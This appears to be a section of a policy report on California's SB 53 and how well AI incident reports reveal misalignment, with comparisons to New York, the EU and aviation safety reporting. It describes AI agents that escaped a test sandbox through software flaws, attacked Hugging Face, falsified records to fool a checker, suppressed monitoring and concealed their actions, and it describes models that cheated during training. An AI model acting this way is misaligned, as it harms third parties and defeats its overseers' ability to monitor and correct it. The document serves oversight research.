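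The most specific accusations of noncompliance come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and both concern OpenAI. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring protections against deception and sabotage for any model with that rating. OpenAI responded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an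 investigation.

The September allegation is simpler. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, and counted at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident" that it complied. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices matched particular regulations. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control.

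OpenAI's February answer is at least arguable, because the dispute was about how to read a sentence. In its September answer, the company did not explain why the tiers are missing. Both disputes concern published frameworks, so neither shows that OpenAI withheld an incident report. The missing tiers could still affect reporting, because deciding whether a deceptive model shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk requires knowing what the risk was before. A published tier for loss of control would have given Cal OES at least a crude starting point for checking the company's judgment.

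## Would a filed report show that a model was misaligned?

A report that meets SB 53's minimum requirements can be a few lines long. Cal OES would learn from it that something had happened, but usually could not tell whether the model was misaligned or the company had set up a test badly.

### What a report must contain

The text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four things that a report covers:

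- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Early reports are likely to be incomplete, and a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. California gives developers 15 days to report, but OpenAI was still giving outside researchers a more complete set of records on the Hugging Face attack 26 days after linking its agents to the attack.

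The most revealing item in a report could be the reasons the incident qualifies. To report under the deception category, a company has to say that its model deceived it to subvert the company's controls, and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A legislator could understand that admission without technical training. But the law requires no supporting evidence, so a company could probably just repeat the statute's wording. Under the other three categories, the reasons would be an injury, a death or a very large loss, none of which explains why the model acted as it did.

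The EU AI Act requires only "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", according to the passage that act legal quotes. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice must also describe the chain of events and, later, analyze the root cause. California requires neither beyond whatever the company puts in its short statement.

### What a reader needs to know

A short statement about Anthropic's breaches could leave out how differently the three Claude models involved behaved. One carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another stopped. According to CyberScoop, the third, Claude Mythos 5, noticed that it was on the open internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the system date was in 2026.

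The sentence "During a cybersecurity test, a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" would accurately describe all three cases, but a reader could not tell from it which model knowingly continued and which one stopped.

Arnold and Llerena relay questions that Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, asked in July about the Hugging Face attack. He wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, and how hard it was to stop them.

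The answers would help a reader choose between explanations. An agent that leaves through an obvious hole in its sandbox has shown less skill than one that discovers an unknown software flaw. An agent told to succeed by any means might have been following its instructions when it broke out. Casper also asked whether the models were "helpful-only", meaning not trained to refuse harmful requests. Misbehaviour by such a model is weaker evidence about the product that the public uses.

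Arnold and Llerena would also ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for independent investigators include whether an agent actively deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. These questions help distinguish an accident in one test from a tendency that the model will show again.

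The table compares these needs with the required contents. The EU column applies to companies that have signed the Code.

| What a reader needs | SB 53 report | EU reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and incentives | Not required | Instructions should appear among the model's inputs in the root-cause analysis |
| Safeguards removed | Not required | The analysis covers safeguards that failed, so a company might omit those it switched off |
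| Difficulty of the escape | Not required | Partly covered by the chain of events |
| Signs of concealment | Only as a reason for reporting under the deception category | No separate item, though the model's outputs may show it |
| Earlier warnings | Not required | Related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model |
| Whether the behaviour recurs | Not required | The same patterns, with no duty to repeat the test |

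### The shortest lawful report of the Hugging Face attack

Suppose OpenAI had decided that the attack was reportable in California. These three invented sentences would appear to satisfy the law:

> Between 8 and 13 July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents bypassed network restrictions and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The incident qualifies because a frontier model used deceptive techniques against us to subvert our controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use of the model.

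The report doesn't identify the model or the victim, and a reader can't tell from it whether there were two agents or 700. A sceptical official could reasonably suspect that an engineer had misconfigured a network and that the company's lawyers had reported it out of caution. OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July was already more informative.

The two reports published on 26 August were far longer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's was 37 pages and the joint report by METR and Redwood Research was 91. Together they contain at least partial answers to every question in the table.

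The agents had to use one permitted flaw for each task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Impossible tasks clearly helped cause the attack, which supports the view that the test was faulty. But they don't explain why agents carried on after recognising that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task.

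The agents lacked hacking filters, as well as the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. Wijk and colleagues understood that the main research model was neither a helpful-only version nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent.

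Parts of the escape were difficult. In July the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service. The first message board, in May, required no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them leave files there. Stopping the agents also took work. On 20 July OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They did not stop all training and use of the main research model until 25 July.

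Besides looking at falsified transcripts, Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had considered telling a human what was going on. They found between three and six in about 1,300 transcripts, and none of those agents told a human.

An earlier warning came on 8 May, when an agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task offline tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed, but other agents succeeded later that month.

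OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the main research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original instead. The training process rewarded the copying, which made similar behaviour more likely. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

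Details like these make the three-sentence report look almost useless as evidence of misalignment. The last two are especially important because they suggest that training had taught the models to get around obstacles and that the problem occurred in more than one model and in more than one week.

The long reports also contain details that anyone can understand and that a summary would probably lose. Whoever chooses which details to quote can make an incident seem more or less alarming. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and one agent was told it could go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". But when an agent asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

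### What the outside researchers could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the message board in May, the training runs in which cheating increased, and the events of 19 July on OpenAI's own network.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The question was fair, and the design had contributed, but of the seven it was the most likely to direct attention towards a faulty test.

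The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and repairs. They also left out three subjects that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

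OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. In METR's copy, Wijk and colleagues explain that their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also acknowledged that, while negotiating the text, they had worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful, though Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings.

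Because there was so much material, the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigation still has value. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and did not pay them, though it let them use its models for free. But the public evidence about earlier warnings and the effects of training comes almost entirely from OpenAI. An official deciding whether the attack was a one-off would have to take the company's word for the most relevant facts.

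### Experts disagree about what the incidents mean

OpenAI and the outside researchers described the agents' motives differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

The difference is partly one of emphasis. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

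A non-specialist, though, would see these as different kinds of incident. Stealing the answers to a test is a familiar kind of cheating. The scorer version is harder to explain but more worrying, because the agents were studying a check on their conduct in order to defeat it. Describing the incident in a report as theft of the answers would make it easier to understand but also make it sound less serious.

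The two reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it saw to manipulate the record of an agent's actions had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the transcripts and the logs are separate records. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would be more confident in the company's records than someone who read only the other report.

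Companies also differ over whether to call such incidents alignment failures. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic called its own breaches closer to an operational failure. Anthropic says its later, fuller assessment covered four incidents and included a review by Claude of 9.2 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. The company still blamed a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot, but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

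The facts justify some of this difference. Anthropic had misinformed its models about their internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier they knew was there.

People close to the Hugging Face attack disagree about how alarming it was. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot. Both views can be right, because a model can be misaligned without malice, as the boat-racing system was.

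The main disagreement is over how far the finding generalises. OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But people often give AI agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, because a file is missing or a password has expired, which makes that description less reassuring. An account of a single incident cannot show whether agents usually stop at that point or look for a way around the obstacle.

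### The exemption for tests

Controlled tests are better suited than incident reports to showing whether a model is misaligned. A developer can repeat a test hundreds of times, change one instruction and see how the model responds. OpenAI did this after the attack, when it measured how much its product's software and instructions reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to file an incident report when its model deceives it in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, even if the model does so reliably.

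The exemption would probably have covered any deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra through tests designed to elicit deception. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That is evidence of misalignment, and OpenAI clearly took it seriously enough to hold back a product. But a model can exceed its authority without deceiving anyone. If Astra did so openly, the results would fall outside the deception category, whatever the tests were for.

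The exemption is reasonable because companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report every bad result. Some results may reach Cal OES anyway, in the separate summaries that large developers submit about catastrophic risks from internal use. But because of the exemption, incident reports leave out the evidence that could best show whether an incident will happen again.

### What a legible report would look like

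At a minimum, a legible report would state what the developer told the model to do, which safeguards it had removed, what barrier the model crossed and how, whether it hid anything and from whom, what similar behaviour the developer had seen before, and whether the behaviour recurs. It should also state which of these claims an outsider has checked. This invented report of the Hugging Face attack does so in plain language, using facts that were public by the end of August:

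> We gave AI agents hacking exercises and told each one to use a particular flaw in a program. About a fifth of the exercises have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. We had switched off the filters that block hacking in our public products, and had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get online, and exchanged messages through a service meant for something else. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Many recognised that this was outside their task but continued. Some falsified records of their commands to fool an automatic checker, though we saw little sign that they meant to fool people. None alerted us. We had seen similar behaviour in May, and cheating became more common during training. Agents using a different model broke into our own systems on 19 July.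 Outside researchers have examined the events of 7 to 13 July, but not the earlier warnings or the training.

This account is less than a page long and includes evidence for both explanations. The unsolved exercises and missing filters suggest a faulty test, while many agents' knowledge that they were exceeding their task suggests misalignment. Readers who suspect hype can see which parts depend on trusting the company. Quoting some of the agents' reasoning would make the account harder to dismiss, provided that someone independent could check the quotes against the full transcripts.

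Within 15 days of linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI could have described the instructions, the missing filters and the break-in, but not the evidence about falsified records and training, which was not published until late August. A clear report would therefore usually need a follow-up, which the EU's Code requires and SB 53 leaves to the company.

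## Who reads the reports, and what may they pass on?

SB 53 produces three kinds of confidential document about what frontier models do: incident reports, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports from employees. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employee reports to legislators, but are not required to. The law does not provide for passing on the summaries, which are probably the most likely of the three to describe a misaligned model.

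| | Incident report | Internal-use summary | Employee report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A frontier developer or a member of the public | A large frontier developer | An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | Cal OES | Cal OES | The attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company |
| When | Within 15 days of discovery, for developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | Whenever the employee chooses |
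| May the state forward it? | Yes | No provision for it | Yes |
| Exempt from the Public Records Act? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from the state, so the exemption mostly affects journalists, researchers and companies' opponents in court.

### Incident reports

Developers and members of the public use the same online portal to report incidents. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and sits under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it may leave the public's reports unread. Outside researchers revealed the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and if they had reported them to Cal OES, it would not have been required to read the reports.

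The cybersecurity center already shares some kinds of information. Its governing statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, directs it to work closely with the US Department of Homeland Security, share information about cyber threats that it gets from private companies, and warn government agencies and outside partners of attacks. Such warnings would be useful if an AI agent were breaking into one company after another, but they would describe the software flaw and how to fix it. A legislator trying to judge whether models are misaligned needs to know that nobody told the agent to use the flaw, and the center would have no reason to include that in a security bulletin.

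Cal OES is still working out how to sort the information it receives. The Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi co-wrote lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Sorting reports well takes people who can recognize an alarming log, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the study, now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has gone to OpenAI.

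After Cal OES reviews a report, it or the attorney general may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. SB 53 does not require them to consider what legislators would lose by not seeing the report. Officials are free to forward nothing, and they may have to justify forwarding a report that later leaks, so most will probably be cautious unless someone asks for a report.

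Forwarding a report may also weaken its confidentiality. California exempts the reports only from its Public Records Act, which does not govern the Legislature or federal agencies. Those bodies have their own disclosure laws and exceptions, and a company's lawyers could reasonably ask Cal OES which exceptions would protect a forwarded report.

Cal OES can influence policy without forwarding anything. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for stricter AI laws, and it consulted Cal OES while preparing them, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An official who has read a worrying report can shape such advice without revealing its contents. But legislators then receive a conclusion without the evidence for it, which is unlikely to change the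 mind of someone who suspects that misalignment is hype.

### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict these documents to personnel with a specific need to know.

The SB 53 provision that allows forwarding covers incident reports and employee reports but not the summaries. It doesn't expressly forbid sharing the summaries, and the word "personnel" isn't expressly limited to Cal OES staff, so an official might argue that an expert at another agency has a need to know. But a cautious lawyer would answer that legislators listed the two kinds of report and presumably meant to leave the summaries out.

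The restriction might also cover some incident reports, because it applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". A developer must state whether an incident was associated with internal use, and a report of one that was would ordinarily count as related to internal use. The sentence containing the restriction appears in the subdivision about summaries, which suggests that it covers only them. Still, the incidents most relevant to misalignment are likely to happen inside the company, and the wording would give Cal OES an excuse to withhold reports of them.

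The summaries are promising as evidence. A company must submit them whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. They cover models the company may not have released, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. SB 53 also requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, so a company that follows its framework should be thinking about misalignment when it writes the assessment.

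A case from October 2026 illustrates the difference between incident reports and assessments of internal models. According to the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have to report this as an incident only if it met every condition of the deception category, but an assessment of whether internal models could escape oversight would almost certainly have to cover it.

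Arnold and Llerena think that assessments of internal use and unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They give the example of deceptive behaviour that worries a company but does not amount to a reportable incident. Cal OES should also receive more summaries of these assessments than incident reports. If five companies qualify as large frontier developers and each keeps to the quarterly schedule, it will receive 20 summaries a year.

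But the summaries may contain little detail. SB 53 requires companies to summarise "any" assessment, but sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be or how much of it the summary must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company whose reporting duty depends on making a risk assessment has a reason to make fewer of them, or to make them less rigorous. A company could write that it looked at the risk and considers it low, and Cal OES would have no underlying data to dispute this.

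### Employee reports

The state can learn what a company decided not to report from only one of the three documents, the employee report. Suppose a company finds a falsified log and concludes that it does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A safety researcher who disagrees can take the matter to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty for failure to report.

SB 53 protects a researcher from retaliation if she has reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The National Law Review notes that employees can sue over retaliation. The act also provides for an internal reporting channel. Concerns raised only there do not reach the state, so officials cannot pass them on.

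California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a falsified log while repairing a billing system might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed this to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

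CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the expert panel behind the November recommendations proposed extending the protection to contractors and former employees. Both groups can supply evidence of misalignment. Irregular, an outside contractor, knew about the Gemini break-ins before Google did, and some people speak out only as they leave. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed with him, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

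One employee's report is weaker evidence than a company's admission, because the company can say the employee is mistaken or resentful. The report is probably most useful as a reason for the attorney general to demand the company's records.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't require it to send legislators any other document about incidents. The report may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It covers only incidents, so it leaves out the internal-use summaries.

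The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date for Cal OES's annual report. In August 2026, neither the register nor the agency's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, showed a filing. The public should be able to read the report once it is filed, because the register has a column for links to reports and the annual report is not among the documents exempt from the Public Records Act.

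There may be very little to read. Suppose that five companies are covered and that Cal OES has reviewed no qualifying incidents. The whole substance of the report could be this invented sentence:

> In 2026 the Office reviewed no critical safety incidents.

This sentence would be consistent with very different amounts of misalignment, though a legislator might find it reassuring. If frontier models produce 10 episodes of misalignment a year and the legal definition covers 5% of them, the average is one reportable episode every two years. The average is the same if they produce 100 episodes and the definition covers 0.5%. A year with no reportable episodes is equally likely in both cases, so the legislator can't tell from the sentence which case is the real one.

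According to the California attorney general's 2026 complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53's loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury, so Cal OES's annual report could properly omit any of these cases that did not meet the conditions for deception. It could also omit the Hugging Face attack, which Cal OES considers below the threshold. Cal OES may mention such events as background but does not have to.

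Now suppose instead that one company has reported one incident:

In 2026 the Office reviewed one critical safety incident, in which a frontier model used deceptive techniques. The incident was associated with internal use, and nobody was injured.

This is more informative than it looks, because a report in the deception category is an admission by the company. A legislator who knew how that category is defined would have good reason to ask Cal OES for the original report, which it could hand over.

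Cal OES would find it hard to add much, however, because it has only one incident and so nothing to aggregate. If it had reviewed 40 incidents, it could state that 12 involved falsified logs and that 9 happened during training, and no reader could trace a figure to a company. With one incident and five companies, a reader has a one-in-five chance of guessing the company. If the report adds that the model was being tested for hacking in July, anyone who follows the news will know which company it was. To keep the company anonymous, Cal OES would have to remove the instructions, the safeguards and the sequence of events, which readers need to tell misalignment from a badly designed test.

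### New York and Illinois

New York's rules are somewhat more open. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk-management publisher, the RAISE Act allows the DFS office that receives the reports to send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, taking into account factors such as the incident's severity and whether the risk continues. The office must consider sending them to the state attorney general. Both documents are exempt from New York's public-records law, and the exemption expressly continues after the office shares them, which removes one reason California's officials may have for caution.

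The wording differs in smaller ways that point in the same direction:

- California must strongly consider the risks of sharing, whereas New York's office "may consider" them.
- California limits the summaries to people with a specific need to know, and New York to people whom the office has authorised.
- A developer in California can specify its own reasonable schedule for the summaries, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

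The two states also differ on what happens if the federal government adopts reporting rules. Both allow a developer to comply by following an approved federal standard, but New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time. California can approve a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state, in which case Cal OES might stop receiving incident reports.

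New York's annual reports will start a year later, on 1 January 2028. They go to the governor and eight legislators: the presiding leader and the minority leader of each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each. Like California's, they must contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. But they must also include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes it recommends to the act. If the office received no incident reports but read alarming summaries, it could therefore still describe them to legislators in general terms. The same confidentiality limits apply, so this depends on how willing the office is to generalise.

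Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of internal use. They argue that surprising findings about deceptive models are much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois" than in the hands of a federal body with the expertise and authority to act. States have little standing on national security, and after Mythos the federal government took the lead.

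### The European Union

In the EU, serious incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, particularly to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security.

This hasn't stopped the Commission from discussing filings. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* and Euractiv, its spokespeople confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, and later that it had no formal report on the RubyGems incident. They did not say when OpenAI's report arrived or what any report contained. Knowing whether a company has filed is still useful, because it allowed journalists to ask why OpenAI had reported one event and not another.

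Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if both sides have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn things that American law does not require companies to report. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another American company, and OpenAI informally briefed the Commission on its role before it told the public. OpenAI later published a great deal about that attack, but after a less publicized incident, what a company told the Commission in confidence might be the only official record.

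Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the EU's channels for insiders, who can also report. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors. People can submit a report and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The tool covers more people than California's protection does. Anonymity makes retaliation harder, although in a team of six people the company may still guess who wrote the report. California instead gives employees grounds to sue if the company retaliates.

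Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. They can file a complaint if they suspect that the model's provider has broken its obligations, including the duty to report incidents, but they cannot do so anonymously. A company that depends on the provider's goodwill for its main product may therefore hesitate to complain.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

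The best argument for keeping reports confidential is that companies will disclose more if they trust the recipient. Arnold and Llerena accept this, even though they want much wider reporting. They argue that any disclosure law needs clear rules that assure companies their intellectual property will stay private, and they suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to report, confidentiality had a much larger effect than a tenfold increase in the fine.

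Security is another reason for confidentiality, since a report on how an agent escaped may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's agents broke out in July through a previously unknown flaw in the package service's software, and publishing the details immediately could have helped criminals attack everyone else who used it. The danger mostly passes once the maker has released a fix and customers have installed it, but SB 53's exemption has no expiry date.

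Arnold and Llerena argue for sharing reports largely because most of the work lies in producing them. If a report stays in an agency with little authority, society bears most of the burden and gets almost none of the benefit. They want reports to reach governors and legislatures, which they think may help create political consensus. They also defend public discussion of incidents where it is safe. After OpenAI's announcement in July, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies worked out in public which questions mattered, and most of the people able to do that work are outside government.

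California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a harsher complaint, about OpenAI's disclosures rather than the state's secrecy. His lawsuit claims that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency". It also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand its models' behaviour and will keep sharing information with his office. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

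If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the episode also gives some support to the argument for secrecy. A company that expects to be sued says as little as it can, and it might tell more to a regulator that keeps reports confidential. But SB 53 does not really offer companies that protection. The attorney general is one of the two officials who may forward incident reports, which implies that he can obtain them, and only he can seek penalties under the act. The exemption keeps reports from the public, but a company deciding how frankly to write may worry more about the attorney general.

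Trade secrets and unrepaired flaws are also only part of what an incident report might contain. A company could describe its instructions to the agents, the safeguards it had removed and what the agents did without revealing how it trains its models or how to break into anything. SB 53 exempts the whole report from the Public Records Act, including the parts that would help a non-specialist understand what the model did.

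## What do reporting systems in other industries show about secrecy and reform?

The arguments for and against keeping AI incident reports secret can both be right, because confidentiality may bring in more and franker reports but weaken their political effect. Aviation, road safety, medical devices and data protection each handle secrecy differently, and most have done so long enough to show results. Comparing them is only a rough test of this hypothesis, because their reporting systems differ in much more than secrecy.

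### Two flights towards the same mountain

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

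The two flights are unusually close to a natural experiment. News of the near miss stayed inside one company and helped only that company's pilots. The crash led to an investigation with public findings, and within 17 months the country had a new reporting system. But publicity doesn't explain all of the difference, since a crash that kills everyone on board is enough by itself to make governments act.

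The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to learn about near misses before crashes happened. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the FAA recognised that its role in punishing pilots who break its rules would discourage them from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it.

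Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and open to anyone in aviation. According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter for more detail. The analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original. The most useful reports then go into a public, searchable database. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

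Reporters also get some protection. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and that the FAA has not found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. The FAA may still record that the violation occurred.

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began and 8,841 a month in 2023. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000. Since 1976 it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts based on them, or about one for every 280 reports.

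This growth is not clear evidence of trust, because the number of reports depends heavily on how much people fly. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and then recovered. Online filing has probably raised the number too. Nobody has run a similar system without confidentiality for comparison, so the evidence that confidentiality encourages candour is the FAA's own judgement of pilots and the fact that pilots have kept submitting reports for fifty years.

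Many of the resulting changes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway. The best-known change is the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the rule. NASA has no authority to correct safety problems itself, so it could not have imposed the rule.

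The NTSB works in nearly the opposite way. It investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information, can compel evidence, and publishes findings that name the airline. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a paper on what follows AI harms, repeats a common view that shared public databases such as the NTSB's deserve much of the credit for the increase in airline safety. Aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so it is hard to establish how much the databases contributed.

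### Public data on automated driving

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the data with the companies' names, but a company can ask it to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information.

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator under this order left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept additional reporting requirements. The case shows that a regulator needs some other way to learn what happened, even when the law compels companies to report and the public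 can read the reports. It doesn't show that publication made Cruise less candid, since the company might have left the same fact out of a confidential report.

### The hidden reports on medical devices

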